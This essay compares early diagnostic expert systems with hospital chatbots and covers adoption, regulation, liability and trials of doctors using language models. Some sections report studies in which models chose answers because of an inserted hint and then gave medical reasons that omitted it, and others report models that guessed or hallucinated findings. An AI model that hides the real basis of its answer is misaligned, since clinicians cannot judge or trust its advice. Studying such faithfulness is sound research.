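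Non-clinical staff use chatbots too, so figures for a whole hospital include more than clinical use. Stanford Medicine Children's Hospital gave its staff a secure chat tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analyses 30,503 conversations that people in 239 roles had with it between April 2024 and February 2025. Most of the hospital's physicians work for the affiliated university and have a different chatbot, so these conversations show little about how doctors use one.

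Most of the hospital's physicians work for the affiliated university and have a different chatbot, so this large total shows little about how doctors use chatbots.

### What hospitals still refuse

Hospitals have become more willing to buy chatbots, but they have not accepted every use of AI. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) describes the uses that technology leaders, including those at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Reid Health in Indiana, still ruled out in October 2026. Elsewhere, officers have given two main reasons for holding back: the security of patients' data and the danger of letting AI act without a person checking it.

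Under Mount Sinai's agreement with OpenEvidence, doctors can open the app from a patient's record, but the company gets no access to the record. Gavin said that access could come later, after rigorous testing and controls, and that the hospital would not "throw a patient's data over the wall to a private company". Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio delayed connecting Copilot and ChatGPT to its files. Its chief information officer, Denise Zabawski, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* that the hospital first had to finish security work on its shared folders. That work matters because a chatbot can search every file its user is able to open, including any that were left open to that user by mistake.

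*Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a survey of health system leaders. Of those surveyed, 62.5% named misinterpretation of data as the main risk when AI works without human oversight, and 75% relied on people to validate its output. All the published percentages are multiples of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight respondents. Their caution still fits what hospitals have bought, since a chatbot that summarises a record leaves the decision to the clinician.

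Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reported in November that health systems were also abandoning AI products they had bought, because patients had ignored them or Epic's own functions had made them redundant. The examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown. Neither is a general-purpose chatbot for clinicians, but Epic's functions could make one of those redundant too, and doctors might go on using AI through Epic after the hospital dropped it. A cancelled licence could therefore be mistaken for a rejection of chatbots when the hospital had only changed supplier.

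### Faster uptake, from the bottom up

Chatbots have spread much faster than the systems that produced alerts. Most US hospitals acquired those systems only after Congress offered to pay for electronic records. The chatbot OpenEvidence appeared in 2024 and, according to the company, reached about two-thirds of US doctors within about two years, without a subsidy or a mandate.

The comparison makes chatbots look better than it should, because a doctor can start using a free app in minutes, whereas a hospital that installs order entry has to change how every ward works. A fairer comparison is with QMR, which doctors could also run without a hospital's permission. They had to pay for QMR and learn its vocabulary, and too few used it for it to last. OpenEvidence has far more users, but it is not yet clear that it can keep them for as long as DXplain has been in use.

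Saint-Luc in Brussels planned its assistant from the start rather than following its doctors' lead, and it held workshops to ask physicians what they wanted. The developers still copied the look of ChatGPT because they expected physicians to know it already and to need no extra training. Hospitals must give permission before a chatbot can read patients' records, so although doctors at Mount Sinai adopted OpenEvidence on their own, they cannot give it that access themselves.

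## Which obstacles that stopped the early programs still stand?

Several of the obstacles that kept MYCIN and its successors out of use are gone. Doctors could start using OpenEvidence in minutes because it needs no special terminal, coded vocabulary or hospital project to set it up. Other obstacles remain in a new form. For example, nobody has to write rules for a chatbot, but the supplier may replace the model after a hospital has tested it.

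| Obstacle | Early programs | Chatbots in late 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per consultation | 30–90 minutes with MYCIN or INTERNIST-1 | Seconds, plus time to check the answer | Reduced |
| Retyping of data | Doctor typed everything | None where the hospital has connected its records | Reduced |
| Fixed vocabulary | Exact terms only | Ordinary language | Gone |
| Narrow coverage | One field, or about 500 diseases | Almost any topic, with no list of the gaps | Replaced |
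| Access to a computer | Account on a research machine | A phone | Gone |
| Felt need | Doctors seemed satisfied without help | Strong for searching and writing, weaker for decisions | Reduced |
| Cost of upkeep | Specialists revised the knowledge | Supplier replaces the model, hospital retests it | Replaced |
| Explanation | MYCIN displayed the rule it was using | Fluent reasons that may not be the real ones | Replaced |
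| Liability | Open question | Still largely open | Unchanged |

### Time, typing and vocabulary

A chatbot answers in seconds, but the doctor still has to read the answer and, if the decision matters, check it, which can take longer than asking the question. Experience with AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, suggests that fast software may save only a little time overall. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes a study of 1,800 clinicians in which scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, or roughly 3% of that time.

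Doctors can avoid retyping patient information only where a hospital has connected a chatbot to its records. A doctor who uses a personal account still has to describe the patient. A few sentences of ordinary English will do, but they can leave out something important. MYCIN prompted doctors for each fact its rules needed, which was tedious but made omissions less likely. A chatbot can answer from an incomplete description, and the doctor may not notice what is missing.

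INTERNIST-1 accepted only exact terms. A chatbot accepts almost any wording, but the wording can affect its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One of the models reworded each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same for 49% to 90% of the rewordings.

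These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In the example that Bolla and colleagues print, a model changed its diagnosis of a newborn after a rewording that seems to have replaced a cleft palate with "distinct facial features", which removed a clue as well as changing the phrasing. Most of the six models were also small or freely downloadable, and the leading models of late 2026 may well be more consistent.

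### Coverage and access

INTERNIST-1 could not diagnose a disease for which it had no profile. Chatbots don't have this obstacle, because they don't work from a list of diseases and can respond to questions about almost any of them. But the list was also a safeguard, since a doctor could check whether it included a particular disease. Doctors can't check a chatbot's coverage this way, so they depend on it to flag questions it can't answer reliably.

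In Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey, physicians' second-highest demand out of 15 was to be able to use a program anywhere, at any time. It scored +1.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Chatbots on phones meet this demand almost completely, except where doctors need the hospital's permission to connect one to patients' records.

### Do doctors feel a need for advice?

MYCIN's developers believed that most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The spread of chatbots shows that doctors now feel they need help, but mainly with reading and writing. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, more than twice as many doctors used AI to summarise research as to help with diagnosis.

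Workload is one likely reason. Garewal cites an analysis in which patients' messages through online portals rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. He also cites a survey of 120 US health systems in which note-taking was the most common use of AI, at 68%. Doctors know when they need help with a full inbox, but if they feel sure of a wrong diagnosis, they have no more reason to consult ChatGPT than MYCIN.

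A doctor had to be worried enough to spend half an hour at MYCIN's terminal, but asking a chatbot takes a few seconds, so even a slight doubt can justify it. Quicker advice should therefore reach more of the doctors who are somewhat unsure, even if it does nothing for those who are confidently wrong.

### Are a chatbot's stated reasons the real ones?

In 1981, physicians' top demand was that a program explain its advice, and Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors should find the explanation understandable and persuasive. Chatbots do this easily, and usually in better prose than MYCIN's. But when a doctor typed "WHY", MYCIN displayed the rule it was actually using, so the doctor saw the program's real reason even if the rule was bad medicine.

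A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, so the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it matches. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), simply asking a model to explain itself cannot ensure a faithful explanation.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each tied to a phrase in the question. The researchers then blacked out these phrases one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on their six models, and removing a concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time.

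Both groups interpret these results as evidence that the stated reasons often did not determine the answers. The reasons may still have been accurate, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who honestly cites five signs of appendicitis would still diagnose appendicitis if one of them were removed. MYCIN's explanations were accurate by design, but it would also have done badly on this test whenever several rules supported the same conclusion.

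In the study by Bolla and colleagues, removing a cited concept changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%). Spare clues may also explain this odd result. An easy question can stay easy without one of its clues, while a model close to guessing may change its answer after any change to the question.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer, but that existing tests of this faithfulness do not suit such explanations. One difficulty is that a model can give a different answer and a different explanation when someone repeats the question.

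A further experiment by Afolabi and colleagues provides better evidence of unfaithful explanations. They added a hint to each question, a line naming one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without hints, the three models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did and instead gave medical reasons for answers they had evidently chosen because of the hint.

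The method for detecting mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones. The hint also stated the answer bluntly, which most clinical questions don't do, although a doctor who writes "I think this is pneumonia" is giving a hint of sorts. The three companies have since released newer models, so the percentages may no longer hold. The experiment still shows that a convincing medical explanation can leave out the main cause of an answer.

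Doctors may find a chatbot's sources more useful than an accurate account of how it reached its answer. If it cites a guideline and a potassium result, the doctor can look up both and judge the advice, even if the chatbot did not base its answer on them. The Brussels assistant and ChatGPT for Healthcare both list the parts of the record they used. Sources are less useful for fixing errors. When MYCIN gave bad advice, its developers could trace the fault to a rule and change it, but a language model's developers cannot tell from a list of sources why the model misread them.

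### How often chatbots guess

The demand that programs "display an understanding of their own medical knowledge" ranked third in the 1981 questionnaire, at +0.99. The questionnaire did not define this understanding, but it is reasonable to include knowing when not to answer.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it lacks the answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

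A model that guesses less does not necessarily know more. The firm also publishes a combined score, which Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes as rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring refusals. The scores of Google's two models equal the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. If the same formula holds for Claude, the October results work out roughly like this for every 100 questions:

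| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 for Gemini 4 Argon. A specialist who can recognise a wrong answer might prefer Claude, because it leaves fewer questions unanswered. A junior doctor working in an unfamiliar field would probably be safer with a model that declines to answer half the time.

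The questions cover many subjects and are so hard that none of the three models answered more than two-thirds of them correctly, so these rates don't measure how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice. A chatbot that can search journals or the patient's record should also need to guess less often. But the differences between suppliers are large enough that a hospital should ask about them before it buys.

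### Upkeep without rule-writers

The physicians in 1981 thought it rather unlikely (+0.53) that consultation programs would depend on knowledge that was hard to keep up to date. This soon proved too optimistic, as MYCIN's knowledge of antibiotics became outdated. The physicians also wanted programs to learn automatically from medical experts (+0.84), which chatbots do not normally do. If a doctor corrects a chatbot, the correction may affect the rest of the conversation, but it does not usually change the model that the next doctor uses. A chatbot's knowledge becomes more current when the supplier trains a new model or lets the chatbot search recent sources.

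Hospitals therefore no longer need specialists to write rules, and the supplier can spread the cost of training over very many users. But hospitals lose control over what changes and when. A specialist who revised one of MYCIN's rules knew roughly which conclusions the change might affect, whereas a new model can answer any question differently.

New models can be worse than their predecessors in some respects. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon had higher hallucination rates than the models they followed. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on its general index but three points lower on its index of coding tasks, mainly because of a 14-point drop on a question-answering test in which the new model was more likely to omit key facts. The test was about software, not medicine, but omitting key facts would be a serious fault in a summary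 of a patient's record. A hospital that had tested only GPT-6.1 Sol would not know whether its successor had that fault.

A hospital could check for such changes with a fixed set of past cases. Suppose it has 200 cases with agreed answers, and the old model gets 180 right while the new one gets 174. That difference could easily be due to chance if each model also solves several cases that the other misses. The hospital would need more cases and would need to run each one several times. When Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times, the share of runs that gave the same answer averaged between 73% and 96%, depending on the model.

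A hospital can also run the model locally, as Saint-Luc in Brussels does, so that the model changes only when the hospital changes it. Tests of the model then stay valid for longer, but its built-in knowledge ages, as MYCIN's did.

US hospitals have some guidance on testing and monitoring. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published it in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements, which include ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should do the following:

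- Ask suppliers how they validated a product and whether they can validate it locally.
- Name the people responsible for monitoring it.
- Test its quality regularly, either with their own monitoring system or through a contractor, such as the company that supplies their records.

The guidance is voluntary (Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). In 2026 CHAI followed it with more practical playbooks, developed with over 100 healthcare organisations (24x7's *CHAI Releases Governance Playbooks*). The Joint Commission then launched a certification for hospitals that can show suitable governance, safeguards and monitoring (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*).

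A certificate can show that somebody is responsible for checking a chatbot, but not that the version in use today is accurate. The small survey by UPMC's research centre and KLAS suggested that many hospitals may also lack a good place to check one.

### When does a chatbot count as a medical device?

US law exempts decision support from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA set out its interpretation in new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. To be exempt, the software must:

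- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
- work from medical information, such as test results, a discharge summary or a clinical guideline
- support the decisions of health professionals rather than patients, without replacing their judgement
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

The FDA has softened its position on software that gives a single recommendation, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

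One of the FDA's examples of exempt software is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN did something very similar. However, the FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. MYCIN would therefore probably be a device, because it made recommendations for very sick patients with suspected meningitis. For the same reason, drug-interaction alerts can be exempt, but sepsis alarms are devices.

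The guidance has no example of a chatbot or a language model. A general-purpose chatbot fits it awkwardly because one product can go from an exempt use to a non-exempt one between questions. A doctor might ask for a list of asthma treatments, which is the kind of use the FDA exempts, and then upload a heart tracing or ask whether a patient is having a stroke. The legal test depends on the software's intended use, so a supplier can rule out emergencies and images in its instructions, but doctors can still ask about them.

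The condition about reviewing the basis of a recommendation is particularly hard for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, what data they used and how the software's logic applies to the patient. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies. The FDA considers the program a device because it does not supply the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

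By that standard, a chatbot that cites its sources has a better claim to exemption than one that offers only its own reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. But the guidance is not binding and lets suppliers use other methods, so it is uncertain how the FDA would treat a particular chatbot.

In the European Union, the AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes much medical-device software. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Those laws still apply in the meantime.

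### Who is liable for bad advice?

Exemption from the device rules does not settle who pays when advice harms a patient. US malpractice courts generally consider whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A doctor who follows a chatbot's wrong advice is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming the chatbot, especially if a quick check would have exposed the error. The FDA's exemption supports this conclusion because it is based on the assumption that clinicians rely on their own judgement.

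Rejecting a chatbot's wrong advice rarely leads to a claim, because the advice does the patient no harm. A doctor who rejects correct advice faces more legal risk. The hospital may have a log showing that the doctor read the recommendation and did not follow it, much like the record of an overridden alert. A good reason, noted at the time, would help the doctor's defence. Not consulting the chatbot leaves no such log, which gives cautious doctors a legal reason to avoid it.

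The hospital may also be liable, either as the doctor's employer or for choosing and monitoring the chatbot carelessly. The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as a description of what careful hospitals do. The outcome of a claim against the supplier would be harder to predict, because courts might not treat a chatbot's answer as a defective product and the supplier may try to shift the risk to the hospital by contract. Proving what went wrong could also be difficult, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time and the supplier may have withdrawn the model before the case reaches court.

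Courts appear to have had little opportunity to decide how doctors, hospitals and chatbot suppliers should share liability. It is also unclear whether a doctor could be negligent for not consulting a chatbot once most doctors use one. Of the 15 demands in the 1981 survey, physicians gave the lowest score, −0.80, to the idea that a computer consultant should become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

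## Do clinicians decide better with a chatbot than they did with the older programs?

A court would have little reason to find a doctor negligent for not consulting a chatbot unless chatbots improve doctors' decisions. They often do on written test cases, and the gains in most of the recent trials were larger than those doctors got from Iliad and QMR in the 1990s. Trials with real patients are much rarer and have not yet shown that patients do better.

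### A program's accuracy and a doctor's

In a 2026 study described by R&D World, OpenAI's o1 model found the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of early emergency-room cases, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. The model worked alone, so the result does not show how well physicians would have done with its help.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly and a program diagnoses 90. If the doctor always copies the program, they get 90 right. If the two are never wrong about the same patient, and the doctor can always tell which of them is right, the doctor gets all 100. If the doctor accepts the program's advice only when it matches their own diagnosis, they still get 70 right but probably feel more confident.

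The accuracy of a doctor with a program therefore depends on three quantities. Let U be the share of cases the doctor gets right unaided, L the share of those right answers that the doctor then loses, and G the share of wrong answers that the doctor corrects. The doctor's accuracy with the program is

U × (1 − L) + (1 − U) × G.

A more accurate program should raise G and lower L. But both also depend on whether the doctor can recognise good advice, which no test of the program alone can measure.

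### What Iliad and QMR did for their users

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested people using diagnostic programs, whereas the 1994 comparison of four such programs tested only the software. The 216 participants came from three university medical centres that had played no part in developing the programs, and were divided equally among faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students. After training on either Iliad or QMR, each participant worked through nine of 36 cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses first without the program and then with it.

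The correct diagnosis was on the participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards. The researchers lost one participant's data, which leaves 1,935 attempts:

| | On the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

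Participants gained the correct diagnosis in 12.0% of cases and lost it in 6.0%, a net gain of about six percentage points. The net figure doesn't show that they lost one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. In the formula, L was 117 / 764, or 15%, and G was 232 / 1,171, or 20%.

The program may not have caused all of these changes. Participants could list at most six diagnoses, so anyone who added a suggestion to a full list had to drop another diagnosis. People also change their minds when they look at a case again, and no group took a second look without a program. The second look alone could account for some of the gains and some of the losses.

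Students gained more than residents and faculty. The accuracy of the 144 qualified doctors rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a paper on a later trial. QMR helped more than Iliad, with an effect of 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.20.

A small pilot study had already suggested why the effect was modest. *Effects of a Decision-Support System on the Diagnostic-Accuracy of Users* (Elstein, 1996) reports on 16 doctors and students who each worked through nine cases with Iliad. In over 70% of cases, Iliad's output did not change the position of the correct diagnosis on the participant's list. Iliad had nothing useful to add in most cases, since it listed the correct diagnosis in only 38% of them. This may be partly because the researchers had removed the decisive findings.

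Irrelevant suggestions seem to have been less of a problem than missing ones. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) gave QMR to 108 physicians, who did better on cases where its information was better. They could pick out a helpful suggestion even when QMR listed it among irrelevant ones. The study had no comparison group, but it suggests that QMR's long lists did less harm than its critics assumed.

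Isabel, a later program that reminds doctors of diagnoses they may have missed, had a better balance of gains and losses. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 participants added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 12.5% of 751 attempts and dropped none. However, in 44 attempts they dropped an important test they had planned to order. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that when doctors used Isabel for real children with acute illnesses, the average number of diagnoses they considered rose from 2.2 to 3.2. They added no harmful tests or treatments, but the increase does not show that they reached the right diagnosis more often.

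### GPT-4 on the old test cases

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave six of the 105 cases from the 1994 comparison to 50 US physicians at the end of 2023. Nobody had published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and UpToDate, and the other half to use only their usual resources.

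Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the researchers entered the cases themselves.

The trial became well known for this contrast, but GPT-4's score came from only three runs of six cases. Its estimated lead over physicians working without it was 16 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 30. The benefit to physicians who used GPT-4 could also have been as large as the one Friedman and colleagues had found, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 helped doctors less than QMR had.

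Goh and colleagues' later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, was about treatment and testing rather than diagnosis. The researchers gave 92 physicians five cases, revealing the information in stages as might happen in practice. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time the assisted physicians did about as well as the model.

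Physicians using GPT-4 took almost two minutes longer per case, which may have helped them, but they still scored 5.4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for time. The marking scheme didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so the researchers also rated the potential for harm. They found that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it. GPT-4 seems to have helped physicians add good ideas but not remove many dangerous ones.

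### Trials with other designs and newer models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same six cases and marking scheme as the 2024 trial, but gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, compare its opinion with the doctor's and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw GPT-4's opinion before giving their own, and they averaged 85%. The other 43 answered first, averaging 75%, and then averaged 82% after seeing GPT-4's opinion. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%.

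Some doctors did worse with the advice. Among those who answered before seeing GPT-4's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. All but one of the drops were a single point out of four.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. Doctors in one group answered each case, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

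The GPT-5 group scored 25.4% before seeing the suggestions, well below the comparison group, although random assignment should have made the two groups similar. Its members may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise. After seeing the suggestions, they scored 32 points higher than in their first answers but only 20 points higher than the comparison group. Friedman and colleagues could compare participants only with their own first answers, so they may have overstated how much Iliad and QMR helped.

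Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a larger gain from a trial in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Researchers trained 60 physicians to use AI, then gave half of them a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4%, and the others scored 42.6%. The US physicians in the 2024 trial had scored 74% without a model, so the physicians in Pakistan may have had more room to improve.

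Not every recent trial found a gain in accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a medical language model that European regulators have cleared, did not make doctors' diagnoses of rheumatic diseases more accurate, but it reduced the time per case.

| Trial | Program | Help for the comparison | Score without the program | Score with the program | Program alone |
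|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Iliad or QMR | None | 39.5% | 45.4% | – |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Usual resources | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance* | GPT-4 | Usual resources | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with standing instructions | Usual resources | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Trial in Pakistan | A language model | Usual resources | 42.6% | 71.4% | – |
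| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | None | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The gains from language models are mostly larger than the gain from Iliad and QMR, even though most of the doctors without a model could search the web and consult UpToDate, whereas Friedman and colleagues compared the programs with no help. The balance of gains and losses also looks better. The participants in 1999 lost one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. In the kidney trial, doctors corrected 85 wrong answers after a correct suggestion and abandoned only one right answer after an incorrect suggestion.

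The comparison is still loose. The first and last rows count lists that contained the correct diagnosis, while the other rows give scores for a longer answer. The cases also differed in difficulty, and none of these trials gave QMR to some doctors and a chatbot to others. Chatbots probably help doctors more than the older programs did, but the table cannot show how much more.

Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and would probably score higher on their own than the last column shows. The doctors' scores may have changed less, because a better model helps doctors only if they accept its advice.

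*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.4, which is also no longer OpenAI's best. The cases came from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, with some details changed to protect patients. Each of 101 generalist physicians answered two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. They scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone.

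Wu and colleagues also estimated that following an AI system's advice exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, so following even the worst system was safer than doing nothing. But a doctor reading a fluent answer may find it harder to notice a missing test than a wrong drug.

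### Real patients and real records

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, because somebody has already questioned the patient and chosen the relevant facts. A review cited by Bentegeac and colleagues covered 4,609 studies of language models in medicine and found only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, which used the records of 107 consecutive patients at Stanford with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed these patients from their test reports, heart tracings and scans. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, an experimental system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Specialists who did not know which cardiologist had used AMIE then compared the two assessments.

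| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out something important | 17.8% | 37.4% |

In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists also reported that AMIE had produced a hallucination that was probably clinically significant, such as a heart abnormality that was not in the scan report. When a cardiologist questioned that finding, AMIE withdrew it, but there may have been other hallucinations that nobody questioned. Some of the researchers were Google employees. Google has since released much stronger models than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

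The trial is good evidence that a language model can help generalists with messy records. But the cardiologists were reassessing old records, so their decisions did not affect anyone's treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that followed 9,691 patients at Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed about equally often with and without AI.

In a study reported in October 2026, 98 patients in Boston described their symptoms to a Google chatbot, and their doctors received the transcripts before the appointments. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had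 to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they stepped into up to six conversations to put something right or supply more information. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the transcripts improved the doctors' decisions.

### Why do doctors with a model often score below the model?

Goh and colleagues suspected that physicians did not know how to prompt GPT-4 for what they needed. About a third of the physicians given GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before, while the researchers had refined their own prompts. The results from Everett and colleagues support this explanation, since their physicians only had to paste in the case and did much better on the same questions. But those physicians were also more used to chatbots, which may account for part of the improvement.

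The trial in Pakistan seems to support the same explanation but cannot test it, because both groups received the training. The difference between them shows the effect of having the model, not of learning to use it. A proper test would give everyone the model and train only half of them.

The doctors in the kidney trial wrote no prompts and all saw GPT-5's suggestion, so prompting cannot explain the gap there. They corrected their answers in only 85 of the 178 cases where they had answered wrongly and GPT-5 had suggested the right answer. Wu and colleagues likewise found that physicians often left GPT-5.4's good recommendations out of their plans. Sending GPT-5.4 more messages did not predict a better score.

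Perhaps doctors who have formed an opinion are reluctant to give it up, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings rarely changed it. Those who saw the findings at the start agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong, so their accuracy improved only slightly.

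Everett and colleagues found a weaker effect of order. Doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall than those who saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. If the model is usually right, showing its opinion first should raise the average score, since doctors will anchor on a good answer. It should also make them more likely to repeat the model's mistakes. Trials with deliberately wrong advice, such as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), measure that risk directly.

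Models can anchor on doctors too, so a model that sees a doctor's diagnoses before giving a second opinion may repeat them. When doctors gave GPT-4 their own answers along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any doctor's answers.

Newer models seem less prone to this. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published cases with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The notes made GPT-4o 29.8 percentage points less likely to list the correct diagnosis but hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. Doctors can avoid the problem by asking the model before giving their own opinion, although they may then anchor on its answer.

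Doctors may also reject good advice because they distrust its source. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers concluded that the radiologists had given its findings too little weight. If distrust were the main problem, doctors with more confidence in AI should gain more from it. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but their trial was too small to rule it out.

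A doctor can also reject correct advice without distrusting AI in general. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, and the doctors had no reliable way to tell which ones. Some caution was therefore reasonable, even though they would have scored higher by copying every suggestion.

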